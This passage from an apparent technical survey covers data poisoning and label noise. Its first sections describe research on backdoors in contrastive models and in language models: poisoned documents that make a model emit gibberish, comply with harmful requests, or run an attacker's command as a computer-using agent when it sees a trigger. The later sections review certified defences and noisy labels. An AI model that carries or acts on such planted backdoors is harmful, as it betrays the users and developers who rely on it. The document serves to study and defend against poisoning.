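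The second type of attack was a backdoor, meant to make the model assign any image with a small patch to the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, it succeeded about half the time. Earlier clean-label attacks on classifiers trained with labels had needed to poison about 1% of the data on average. Poisoning did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy on ordinary images.

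The poisoning damaged the features themselves. Carlini and Terzis compared the features of pairs of images on a scale where identical directions score 1. Two unrelated images typically scored about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised the score to 0.78. A developer who freezes this extractor and trains a new head on clean labels still starts from features in which the trigger outweighs the content of the picture.

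A new linear head still stopped the patch backdoor from working in some models. Carlini and Terzis fitted these heads to features of 50,000 ImageNet images. The attacks on single images worked with a head whenever they worked without one, and Carlini and Terzis couldn't explain why the two kinds of attack differed.

Training on images alone, without captions or labels, is also vulnerable to poisoning. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes how poisoned, unlabeled images can plant a backdoor in the feature extractor. The classifier built on it then inherits the backdoor.

 

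Loss is an even poorer guide to which images are poisoned in contrastive learning than in training with labels. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a backdoor attack on contrastive learning works only if the network learns both the trigger and the ordinary content of a poisoned image. The loss on poisoned images therefore tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean ones, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish them. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews later attacks and still describes contrastive learning as vulnerable, for graphs as well as for images and text.

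### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Large language models also learn without class labels, by predicting the next token, or piece of text, in documents mostly from the public web. Researchers used to measure the poison as a share of this text, which suggested that larger training sets would be harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

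They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each size about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant only to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the effect was about equally strong. Carlini and Terzis had seen an early sign of this with images. Their backdoor worked equally well with 300 poisoned pairs in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million, but with 75 pairs it weakened once the set grew beyond a million.

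Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

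The Kearns–Li bound, which depends on the share of corrupted examples, applies to error on ordinary inputs, where clean examples counteract corrupted ones. A rare trigger, by contrast, almost never occurs in clean text, so clean documents almost never contradict the planted rule, however many there are. This probably explains much of the result, though it doesn't prove that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution by clean data.

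For general damage to a language model, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

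where ϵ is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with model size and training time. Standard smooth models of learning imply a = 2, so that halving the poison would quarter the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data.

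Two studies from 2026 suggest that some behaviours need more poisoned examples than others. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000.

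Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent that operates a computer runs an attacker's command when it meets a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used for pretraining, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at the end of training.

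| Parameters | Trigger of ordinary text | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean training after pretraining, a case Souly and colleagues hadn't tested, and larger models were more vulnerable. But 0.1% of this training set is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents, and even with that much poison the rare trigger seldom worked. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

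Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

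## Which defences against poisoned training data carry a proof?

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, so a defence against poisoning is easier to trust if it comes with a proof. Existing proofs rest on different assumptions about the attacker and the clean data, and some don't cover the network a developer would actually use.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how far one poisoned example can spread. Their method has three steps:

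1. The program computes a number from each training image and uses it to assign the image to one of k parts. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. It trains a separate network on each part. It sorts the images first and fixes the random seed, so the same part always produces the same network.
3. Each network votes on a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list.

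An image's assignment depends on that image alone, so adding or removing one image changes only one part and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. The number of changes that a prediction is certain to survive is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and the indicator adds 1 for a rival that would win a tie. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 24 votes. Twelve changes can at worst produce a tie, which "cat" wins because it comes first in CIFAR-10's list, so the certificate is 12. If the runner-up were "bird", which comes before "cat", the certificate would be 11. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part.

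The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to compute the certificate. If the training set contains at most 12 changes, the clean set is one of the sets the proof covers, and training on it would have given the same answer.

The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The median certificate is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

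| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, a network trained on only 20 digits is wrong half the time, but the combined vote of 3,000 such networks is accurate. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts gives each network 1,000 images, and the vote's accuracy is about 20 points lower than that of ordinary training on clean labels in the ANTIDOTE experiments. Those experiments used a different network. Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, up to k/2 for k parts, but the networks become too weak to agree.

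Nine changes equal 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Some backdoor attacks on ordinary networks need only 50 altered images, which count as 100 changes, but a vote of 50 networks can never certify robustness to more than 25. The proof therefore can't rule out such attacks, though they might not defeat the vote.

The certificate also applies to an image with a trigger, since the theorem holds for any input. It guarantees that the poison hasn't affected the answer, but a trigger might fool even an ensemble trained on clean data, for example by hiding the object. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore assumes that the trigger can't fool a cleanly trained ensemble. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids this assumption for small triggers by adding random noise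 to the test image and certifying the training and test stages together.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting scheme from images to graphs by assigning each connection to a part based on the features of the two nodes it joins.

### Making better use of the votes

In a simple vote, networks that vote for a third class don't affect which of the two leading classes wins. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which each network votes for whichever of those two it scored higher.

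Suppose 20 of 50 networks vote for "cat", 14 for "dog", 6 for "deer" and the rest for other classes. The lead of six certifies the prediction against three changes. In the run-off, 33 networks prefer "cat" and 17 prefer "dog", so an attacker would need nine changes to reverse the result. The attacker could instead eliminate "cat" in the first round by pushing both "dog" and "deer" ahead of it, which would take eight changes. If no other class does better against "cat" in a run-off, the certificate rises from three changes to seven.

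Rezaei and colleagues also trained several networks on each part and averaged their scores. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts and 16 networks per part, the combined method certified correct predictions for 52.7% of test images against 10 changes, and for 27.5% against 20. Finite Aggregation, an earlier method with overlapping parts and the same number of networks, certified 48.9% and 19.9%.

On CIFAR-10, using 32 networks per part raised the figure for 20 changes to 47.6%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the same step raised the figure only from 58.0% to 58.4%, so the large increase on CIFAR-10 needs independent confirmation.

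*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. Deep Partition Aggregation reaches this limit up to a constant factor, because N examples are enough to train about N/n accurate voting models. If the conjecture is true, larger certificates will have to come mainly from learners that need less data rather than from a fundamentally better scheme.

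### Certificates against changed labels

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can change labels but not images. Randomised smoothing adds noise to whatever the attacker might change and takes a vote over the noisy versions. Here, the noise flips each training label with probability q, and the vote is among the classifiers produced by the noisy training sets.

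If an attacker changes a few labels, the distribution of noisy training sets shifts only slightly, so a large majority must survive. For two classes, let p be the share of the vote that the winning class receives. The prediction is certain to survive r changed labels if

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

With q = 0.1, certifying 100 changes requires a majority so large that only about one noisy training set in 10¹⁵³ gives the other answer. With q = 0.4, one in 44 million is enough, but training on such noisy labels makes a clear majority less likely. A tighter calculation by Rosenfeld and colleagues certifies about twice as many changes for the same majority.

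No one could train enough classifiers to verify such odds by sampling, so Rosenfeld and colleagues restrict the method to linear classifiers with a squared-error loss on fixed features. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the images. The Chernoff bound, an inequality for sums of independent random terms, limits the probability of the opposite answer without sampling, so the certificate is deterministic.

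On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR features, the smoothed classifier classified half of the test images correctly, with a proof that changing up to 175 training labels would not alter those predictions. In a test with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker could reverse more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions by changing at most 23 labels per test image. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images under the same attack. The certificates hold even if the attacker chooses a different set of labels to change for each test image.

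Levine and Feizi more than doubled the CIFAR-10 result with a version of their vote that defends only against changed labels. Because the attacker can't change the images, all the voting classifiers can share one feature extractor, trained on all the images without using their labels. Each classifier then needs only a linear head trained on the labels in its own part of the data.

| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | Accuracy of one head | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
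|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 heads | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 heads | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each head trains on only 50 labels, but the vote loses less than two points of accuracy. Good features reduce the number of labels each head needs, as the conjecture requires for larger certificates. The proof does not cover attackers who can alter images, because changing even one image might affect the shared extractor's features, which all 1,000 heads use.

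A specialised version gave a much stronger guarantee for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. It certified 95.5% of test images against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels. Presumably, the images alone are almost enough to separate the two digits, so the labels are only needed to identify which group is which.

### Counting how many labels each voter can lose

Levine and Feizi assume that a single changed label can reverse any voter, but many voters take more changes to reverse. Suppose ten voters split eight to two and each needs 30 changed labels to switch. If ties go to the leading class, an attacker must reverse four voters, which takes 120 changes. The exact certificate is then 119 changes, but the original formula gives only 3.

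Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate this for extremely wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training is equivalent to a simpler method based on the kernel K described earlier, a measure of one image's influence on another. With two classes and strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights), the prediction for a test image t is the sign of

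$$\sum_i \tilde y_i\, K(x_i, t)$$

where the labels are +1 and −1. The best attack is to change the labels with the largest contributions first. If the sum is 95 and the largest contributions are 5 each, every change lowers it by 10, so ten changes reverse the answer and nine can't. With more than two classes, the calculation gives close upper and lower bounds for each voter.

On CIFAR-10, with networks trained on a regression loss, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, so more parts can weaken a certificate once the proof accounts for each voter's own robustness. These medians cover only correctly classified images and aren't comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392.

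Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single wide network without a vote. Some CIFAR-10 predictions remained certified against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas a vote of 1,000 heads can certify at most 500 under the original formula. The proof is exact only for infinite width, but a real network gets closer to the kernel method as its layers get wider.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process itself, which it describes as complementary to voting. This kind of certification relies on bounding a network's possible parameters, and the bounds are hard to keep tight. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds from an existing technique became uninformative after only a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

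### Why influential poison stands out

Filtering tries to find and remove the poisoned examples. Its theory comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin, and starts with the average of a set of points. Suppose a share ε of the points is corrupted and their centre lies a distance Δ from the centre of the clean points. The overall average then moves by εΔ, and the corrupted points add at least

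$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. If 1% of the points are to move the average by one unit, they must lie 100 units away on average, which adds 99 to the variance. When the clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction, nobody could miss this. To move the average by only 0.1, the corrupted points need a distance of 10 and add about 1, so they are much easier to hide.

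A filter uses this relation in reverse. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, removes points that lie far out along it, and repeats until their variance isn't suspiciously large in any direction. If σ² is the largest variance of the clean points in any direction, the remaining poison can move the average by at most the order of σ√ε, an error that more data can't remove.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to training. A model stops learning when the average gradient of its loss is zero, so poisoned examples can shift the result only by shifting that average. Sever trains a model, removes examples whose gradients lie far out in the direction of greatest variance, and trains again. If the clean gradients have bounded variance, Sever finds parameters at which their average is at most on the order of σ√ε.

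For a convex loss, such as that of a linear classifier, a small gradient means the clean loss is close to its minimum, provided the parameters stay within a bounded region. A deep network can have a small gradient and still perform poorly. The theorem also covers only the model's average performance, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction for an individual input, such as a particular red truck. Levine and Feizi point out that it relies on assumptions about the clean data, which their own certificates don't need.

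### Filtering network features

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use features instead of gradients to filter the data. They train an ordinary network on the poisoned data. For each recorded label, they find the direction in which the features of the images with that label vary most, and remove the images farthest from the average along it. Then they train a new network on the remaining images.

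Poison is easier to see within a single label. The 250 backdoor images in the earlier example are only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but they are 4.8% of the 5,250 images labelled as the target class. Their centre must lie about 4.7 standard deviations from the clean images' centre to add as much variance in that direction as the clean images have.

The filter can still miss the poison if the clean images vary strongly in some other direction. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 100 along a direction that reflects the camera angle and 1 along the direction of the trigger. If the poison raises the variance along the trigger direction to 2.6, the filter still scores images along the camera-angle direction and removes those taken from unusual angles. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the covariance of the clean features with robust statistics, then rescales the features so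 that the clean ones vary about equally in every direction. The trigger direction then has clearly the largest variance.

The theory of these filters takes a set of features as given and assumes that the clean and poisoned ones are far enough apart. In practice, the network learns those features from the poisoned data, and no theorem guarantees that training will separate them enough. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, a patch had a large effect on the features, which suggests that training often does separate them. But an attacker who knows about the filter can try to design poison whose features blend in with the clean ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which sufficiently strong attackers defeated defences that remove suspicious examples.

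An extractor trained on trusted data would avoid this circularity, but its features might not capture the trigger. The poisoned images would then look like ordinary members of their original classes. A filter could still find them if their labels were wrong, but probably not in a clean-label attack.

### Small changes to many images

Voting and filtering defences rely on most of the training data being intact, but an attacker may alter every image by an amount too small to notice. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that adversarial training limits the harm. At each step, this method looks for the small alteration of each training image that most increases the model's loss on it, then trains the model on the altered image.

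If the attacker moved each image by at most ε and left its label correct, the average loss on clean data satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert x' - \hat x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where x is the clean image and x̂ is the poisoned one. The proof takes one step. Since x lies within ε of x̂, it is one of the candidates in the maximum, so the largest loss among them can't be smaller than the loss at x. The result holds for any network, even if the attacker moved every image.

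The bound helps only if the right-hand side is small. If the network misclassifies 40% of poisoned images under the worst alteration, clean error could be as high as 40%. The developer can only estimate the worst-case error rate from a finite dataset, and the search may miss the worst alteration. A ten-step search makes each training step take roughly 11 times as long, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

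In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) certify individual predictions against an attacker who changes a limited number of training images by a limited amount. They draw many random samples of the training set, called bags, add noise to the images, train a classifier on each bag and take a vote. The framework can also cover changed labels and a small trigger added to the test image.

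Sampling reduces the noise needed to hide the poison. In the two-digit MNIST task, poisoning 2% of the training set changes 260 images. Noise added to the whole set would have to be proportional to √260 (about 16) times the distance each image moved. A sampled bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, so the factor falls to √2 (about 1.4).

Rose and Oprea tested backdoors that moved each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 2% of the data poisoned, their method certified more than 45% of test images, while an earlier method without sampling certified none once the poisoned share exceeded 0.5%. But 45% is low for a task with two classes, because a classifier that always answered "7" would be right about half the time regardless of any poisoning.

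The advantage also disappears quickly as the allowed movement grows. On the full MNIST dataset, the certificates were much larger than those from sampling alone at a limit of 1, but almost the same at a limit of 2. The method requires 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the program estimates the vote by sampling, Rose and Oprea use a confidence level of 99.9%.

### When is a backdoor possible at all?

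Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask what makes a type of classifier vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every clean image. A linear classifier can give this pixel any weight without changing its predictions on clean data, so an attacker can use poisoned examples to teach it that a white corner means "cat". A classifier that had to ignore that pixel could not learn this backdoor.

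The memorisation capacity of a type of classifier is the number of separate groups of inputs, all practically absent from clean data, that it can label in any way while remaining correct on clean data. If this capacity is zero for the inputs that an attacker's triggers can create, no classifier of that type can learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data. If it is at least one, some trigger works against a learner that minimises its training error, given enough poisoned examples.

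The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the type of classifier, not on the size of the clean training set. Souly and colleagues likewise found that larger training sets didn't require more poisoned documents.

The result is mostly a warning for deep networks, because a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels has plenty of spare capacity. Removing that capacity would probably reduce accuracy on rare but legitimate inputs. Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain assumptions, finding the poisoned examples and learning a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems, so a defence that solves one largely solves the other.

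### What each proof assumes, certifies and costs

| Defence | Main assumptions | What the proof guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | limited number of added or removed examples | a particular prediction stays the same | k networks; large loss of accuracy on photographs |
| The same vote for changed labels | intact images; limited number of changed labels | a particular prediction stays the same | one shared extractor and k heads |
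| Smoothing of labels | intact images and features; linear classifier | a particular prediction stays the same | lower accuracy |
| Exact certificates for wide networks | changed labels only; infinite width | the number of changes that a prediction can survive | strong regularisation; heavy computation for some versions |
| SEVER | clean gradients with bounded variance | a small average gradient on clean data | repeated training; remaining error of order σ√ε |
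| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | poisoned features far from clean ones | detection of poison in the given features, not in how the network learned them | training twice; loss of some clean examples |
| Adversarial training | correct labels; every image moved by at most ε | an upper limit on average clean loss | many times the computation; lower clean accuracy |
| Bags with added noise | limited number of images, each moved a limited distance | a particular prediction stays the same, with 99.9% confidence | thousands of classifiers; lower accuracy |
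| No excess capacity | no spare capacity for the attacker's triggers | a backdoor must reduce clean accuracy | excludes ordinary deep networks |

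## Do the methods work on real data and in large models?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the label errors on purpose, so they knew the noise rate. They also tested on clean labels and usually trained small networks from scratch. A developer with a real dataset knows much less about its errors and often starts from a large model that someone else trained on data with its own errors.

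### Human and artificial errors

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, which allows a direct comparison because every training image has both a human label and its original one. Three crowd workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and CIFAR-10N has three noise rates because it uses their answers in different ways. A majority vote is wrong for about 9% of the images, and the label of one randomly chosen worker is wrong for about 18%. The noisiest version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, so about 40% of its labels are wrong, more than twice the average worker's error rate.

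These rates suggest that the errors depend on the image. If each worker mislabelled a random 18% of the images, at least one of the three would be wrong on 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%, of them. The real figure is lower because the workers tended to mislabel the same images. Some of this overlap could come from some classes being harder to label, but statistical tests in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that errors also depend on the image within a class.

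The type of error also affects how methods compare. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the noisiest human labels and for artificial errors designed to match them.

| | Human errors | Matched artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Co-teaching | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Co-teaching gains six points on the human errors but looks slightly worse than doing nothing on the artificial ones. This is surprising because the theory behind small-loss selection covers errors that depend only on the class. One possible reason is that people mislabel ambiguous pictures most often, and dropping these pictures does little harm even when the filter can't separate wrong labels from correct ones.

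Researchers have tried to make artificial label errors more realistic by letting them depend on the image. A common method trains a network on clean labels and uses its mistakes as noisy labels. Li and Zhu object that this imitates the mistakes of networks rather than people. They propose generating noise that copies the transition matrix of real errors and the way those errors concentrate in feature space.

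### Clothing1M and WebVision

The errors in Clothing1M have another source, the text used to label its pictures. Its creators collected pictures from shopping websites and searched the surrounding text for the names of the 14 classes. According to Li and Zhu, they kept a picture only if exactly one name appeared, and used that name as its label. A photograph of a jacket whose description mentions only the shirt underneath would therefore be labeled a shirt. Nobody checked most of the pictures, but people did check separate sets of 47,570 training, 14,313 validation and 10,526 test images.

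Progress on this dataset has been modest. Standard training scores about 69%, and ELR+, the best of the noise-handling methods described earlier, reached 74.8% in 2020. Checked labels helped more, raising Patrini and colleagues' loss-corrected network to 80.4%, although the checked set was only a twentieth the size of the noisy one.

Experiments on Clothing1M usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the 69% accuracy of standard training includes any benefit from pretraining. The usual comparisons don't include the same methods trained from random weights, so the size of that benefit can't be determined from them. On other datasets, better features have sometimes helped more than better handling of noise. On CIFAR-100N, for example, a linear head on DINOv2 features beat methods designed for noisy labels. On WebVision, adding contrastive pretraining to early-learning regularisation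 raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

Small gaps between methods on these datasets may also be due to chance. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, note that most papers train on only the first 50 of WebVision's 1,000 classes and test on the validation sets of WebVision and ImageNet. Each of these test sets has 50 images per class, or 2,500 in total, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Clothing1M has a larger test set, which reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points, roughly the gap between Masking and LCCN.

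### Tuning with information that users lack

Many methods have settings that depend on the noise, and researchers often tune these settings on clean validation data. Cordeiro and Carneiro list this reliance on clean data as a drawback of several families of methods. Meta-learning usually requires a clean validation set, and weights for individual examples are hard to choose without one. Comparing such methods with methods that use only noisy labels is unfair unless those methods can also use the clean labels. The simplest way to use clean labels is to train on them, and the Clothing1M result shows that this can be a strong baseline.

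Pickler and colleagues tuned the networks in their detection benchmark on noisy validation data, because checking the labels would take the manual work that detection is meant to save. This is more realistic than tuning on clean data, though noisy validation data can favour the wrong network under pair noise. However, they gave every detector the true noise rate and assumed that someone would correct every flagged label perfectly. These assumptions make detectors easier to compare, but the scores give little indication of the final accuracy a user would get.

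Of this missing information, the noise rate is probably the easiest to obtain. If a developer checks 400 randomly chosen labels and finds that 40% are wrong, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. Estimating a whole transition matrix requires checking far more labels, especially with 100 classes.

### Errors in the test sets

The labels used for testing can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets. Their program compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged the most doubtful labels. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example and could choose the recorded label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. For two very large datasets,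 the workers checked only a sample.

The workers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, with large differences between datasets:

| Test data | Labels found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet validation set | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw sketches | 10.12% |

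Experts examined ImageNet images that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which would put the share of labels with problems in the whole validation set near 20%. Most of these problems were milder than a plain mistake. Both the recorded label and the alternative applied in 9.1% of the images, and the alternative was clearly better in only 3.2%.

If errors in test labels were random, they would lower the scores of all good models by about the same amount. Systematic errors are worse, because a model scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as the labellers. This matters for research on noisy labels, where a method can fail by learning those mistakes. Papers on WebVision also report accuracy on the ImageNet validation set as a clean test, although about 6% of its labels are wrong even by the lower estimate.

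Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. They then looked only at the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On these images, the large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. The small ResNet-18 went from last to first. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. They suggest that larger models fit systematic labelling errors more closely.

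The way these images were chosen may explain part of the reversal. The model that flagged errors in ImageNet was a ResNet-50, and an image entered this group only if the workers preferred that model's alternative label. This gave an advantage to networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 ranked first and second. The same pattern appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, but the corresponding group had only 18 images. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that small networks are better for noisy data, though it is still a good reason to check test labels.

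### Noise in pretraining data

A developer who downloads a pretrained model usually can't inspect its training data, let alone repair the labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, studied what errors in those data do to later tasks. They trained 50-layer networks in two ways:

- on ImageNet, after changing some of the class labels to other classes at random
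- on YFCC15M, a collection of image–text pairs, after swapping some of the descriptions between pairs

The share of errors was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Chen and colleagues then froze each feature extractor and fitted new linear heads with clean labels. For familiar test data, they trained and tested the heads on the same kind of picture, in 14 tasks. For unfamiliar data, they trained the heads on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on another, such as sketches.

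Average accuracy on familiar data rose as the error rate in the pretraining data increased to 5% or 10%, then declined. On unfamiliar data, accuracy fell as soon as there were any errors and kept falling as the error rate increased. A developer who tests a pretrained model only on familiar pictures could therefore conclude that noisy pretraining data are harmless, or even useful.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the singular values of the features, which measure how strongly the features vary along each direction. They divided each singular value σ by the sum of all of them and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares:

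$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i s_i \log s_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.64, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give 1.09 because the variation is spread more evenly. Noise in pretraining raised the entropy and reduced the share of the largest singular value. Chen and colleagues argue that some additional directions help a new head separate familiar classes, but that with more noise these directions increasingly serve to memorise errors. They link poor results on unfamiliar data to the weaker dominant direction. These are correlations in one network architecture, though the claim that additional directions can help agrees with Umar and colleagues' finding that some noise could make the features of narrow networks more informative.

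Their remedy, NMTune, leaves the extractor unchanged and passes its features through a small two-layer network before the new head. Three extra loss terms keep the new features close to the old ones, discourage different features from carrying the same information, and strengthen the dominant direction. The table compares NMTune with a linear head and with the same network without the three terms. Scores are percentages averaged over several tasks.

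| Pretrained model | Test data | Linear head | Small network | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, trained on labelled images | familiar | 81.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| | unfamiliar | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L, trained on 2 billion image–text pairs | familiar | 86.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| | unfamiliar | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI's text-ada-002, a text model | familiar | 57.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| | unfamiliar | 44.1 | 51.3 | 53.5 |

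The three terms add between 1 and 2.2 points over the small network alone. For the text model, most of the improvement comes from the small network itself. The results don't show that NMTune repairs damage from noise, because there are no versions of these models pretrained on clean data to compare with. In the controlled experiment, NMTune also improved features from clean pretraining. Its practical advantage is that a developer needs only the model's output, not its weights.

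### Images with the wrong captions

Mismatched image–text pairs are common even in filtered collections. Han and colleagues' 2025 survey gives the example of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million pairs filtered from 5 billion candidates. Between 3% and 20% of the pairs, or 90,000 to 600,000, still don't match. These accidental mismatches far outnumber the 300 pairs planted for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, but they share no trigger that a model could learn.

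The first method designed for this problem, NCR, borrows DivideMix's two networks and bell curves to split the pairs into probably matched and probably mismatched ones. Its training loss is a triplet loss, which asks an image to be more similar to its own caption than to another one by at least a margin m:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; m - S(\text{image, own caption}) + S(\text{image, other caption})\big)$$

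S is the similarity of the two feature vectors. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.45 to its own caption and 0.40 to another. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.15, so the training step pulls the image and its caption closer together. If the caption is probably wrong, NCR reduces the margin. With a margin of 0.02, the loss is zero and the pair has no influence on the training step.

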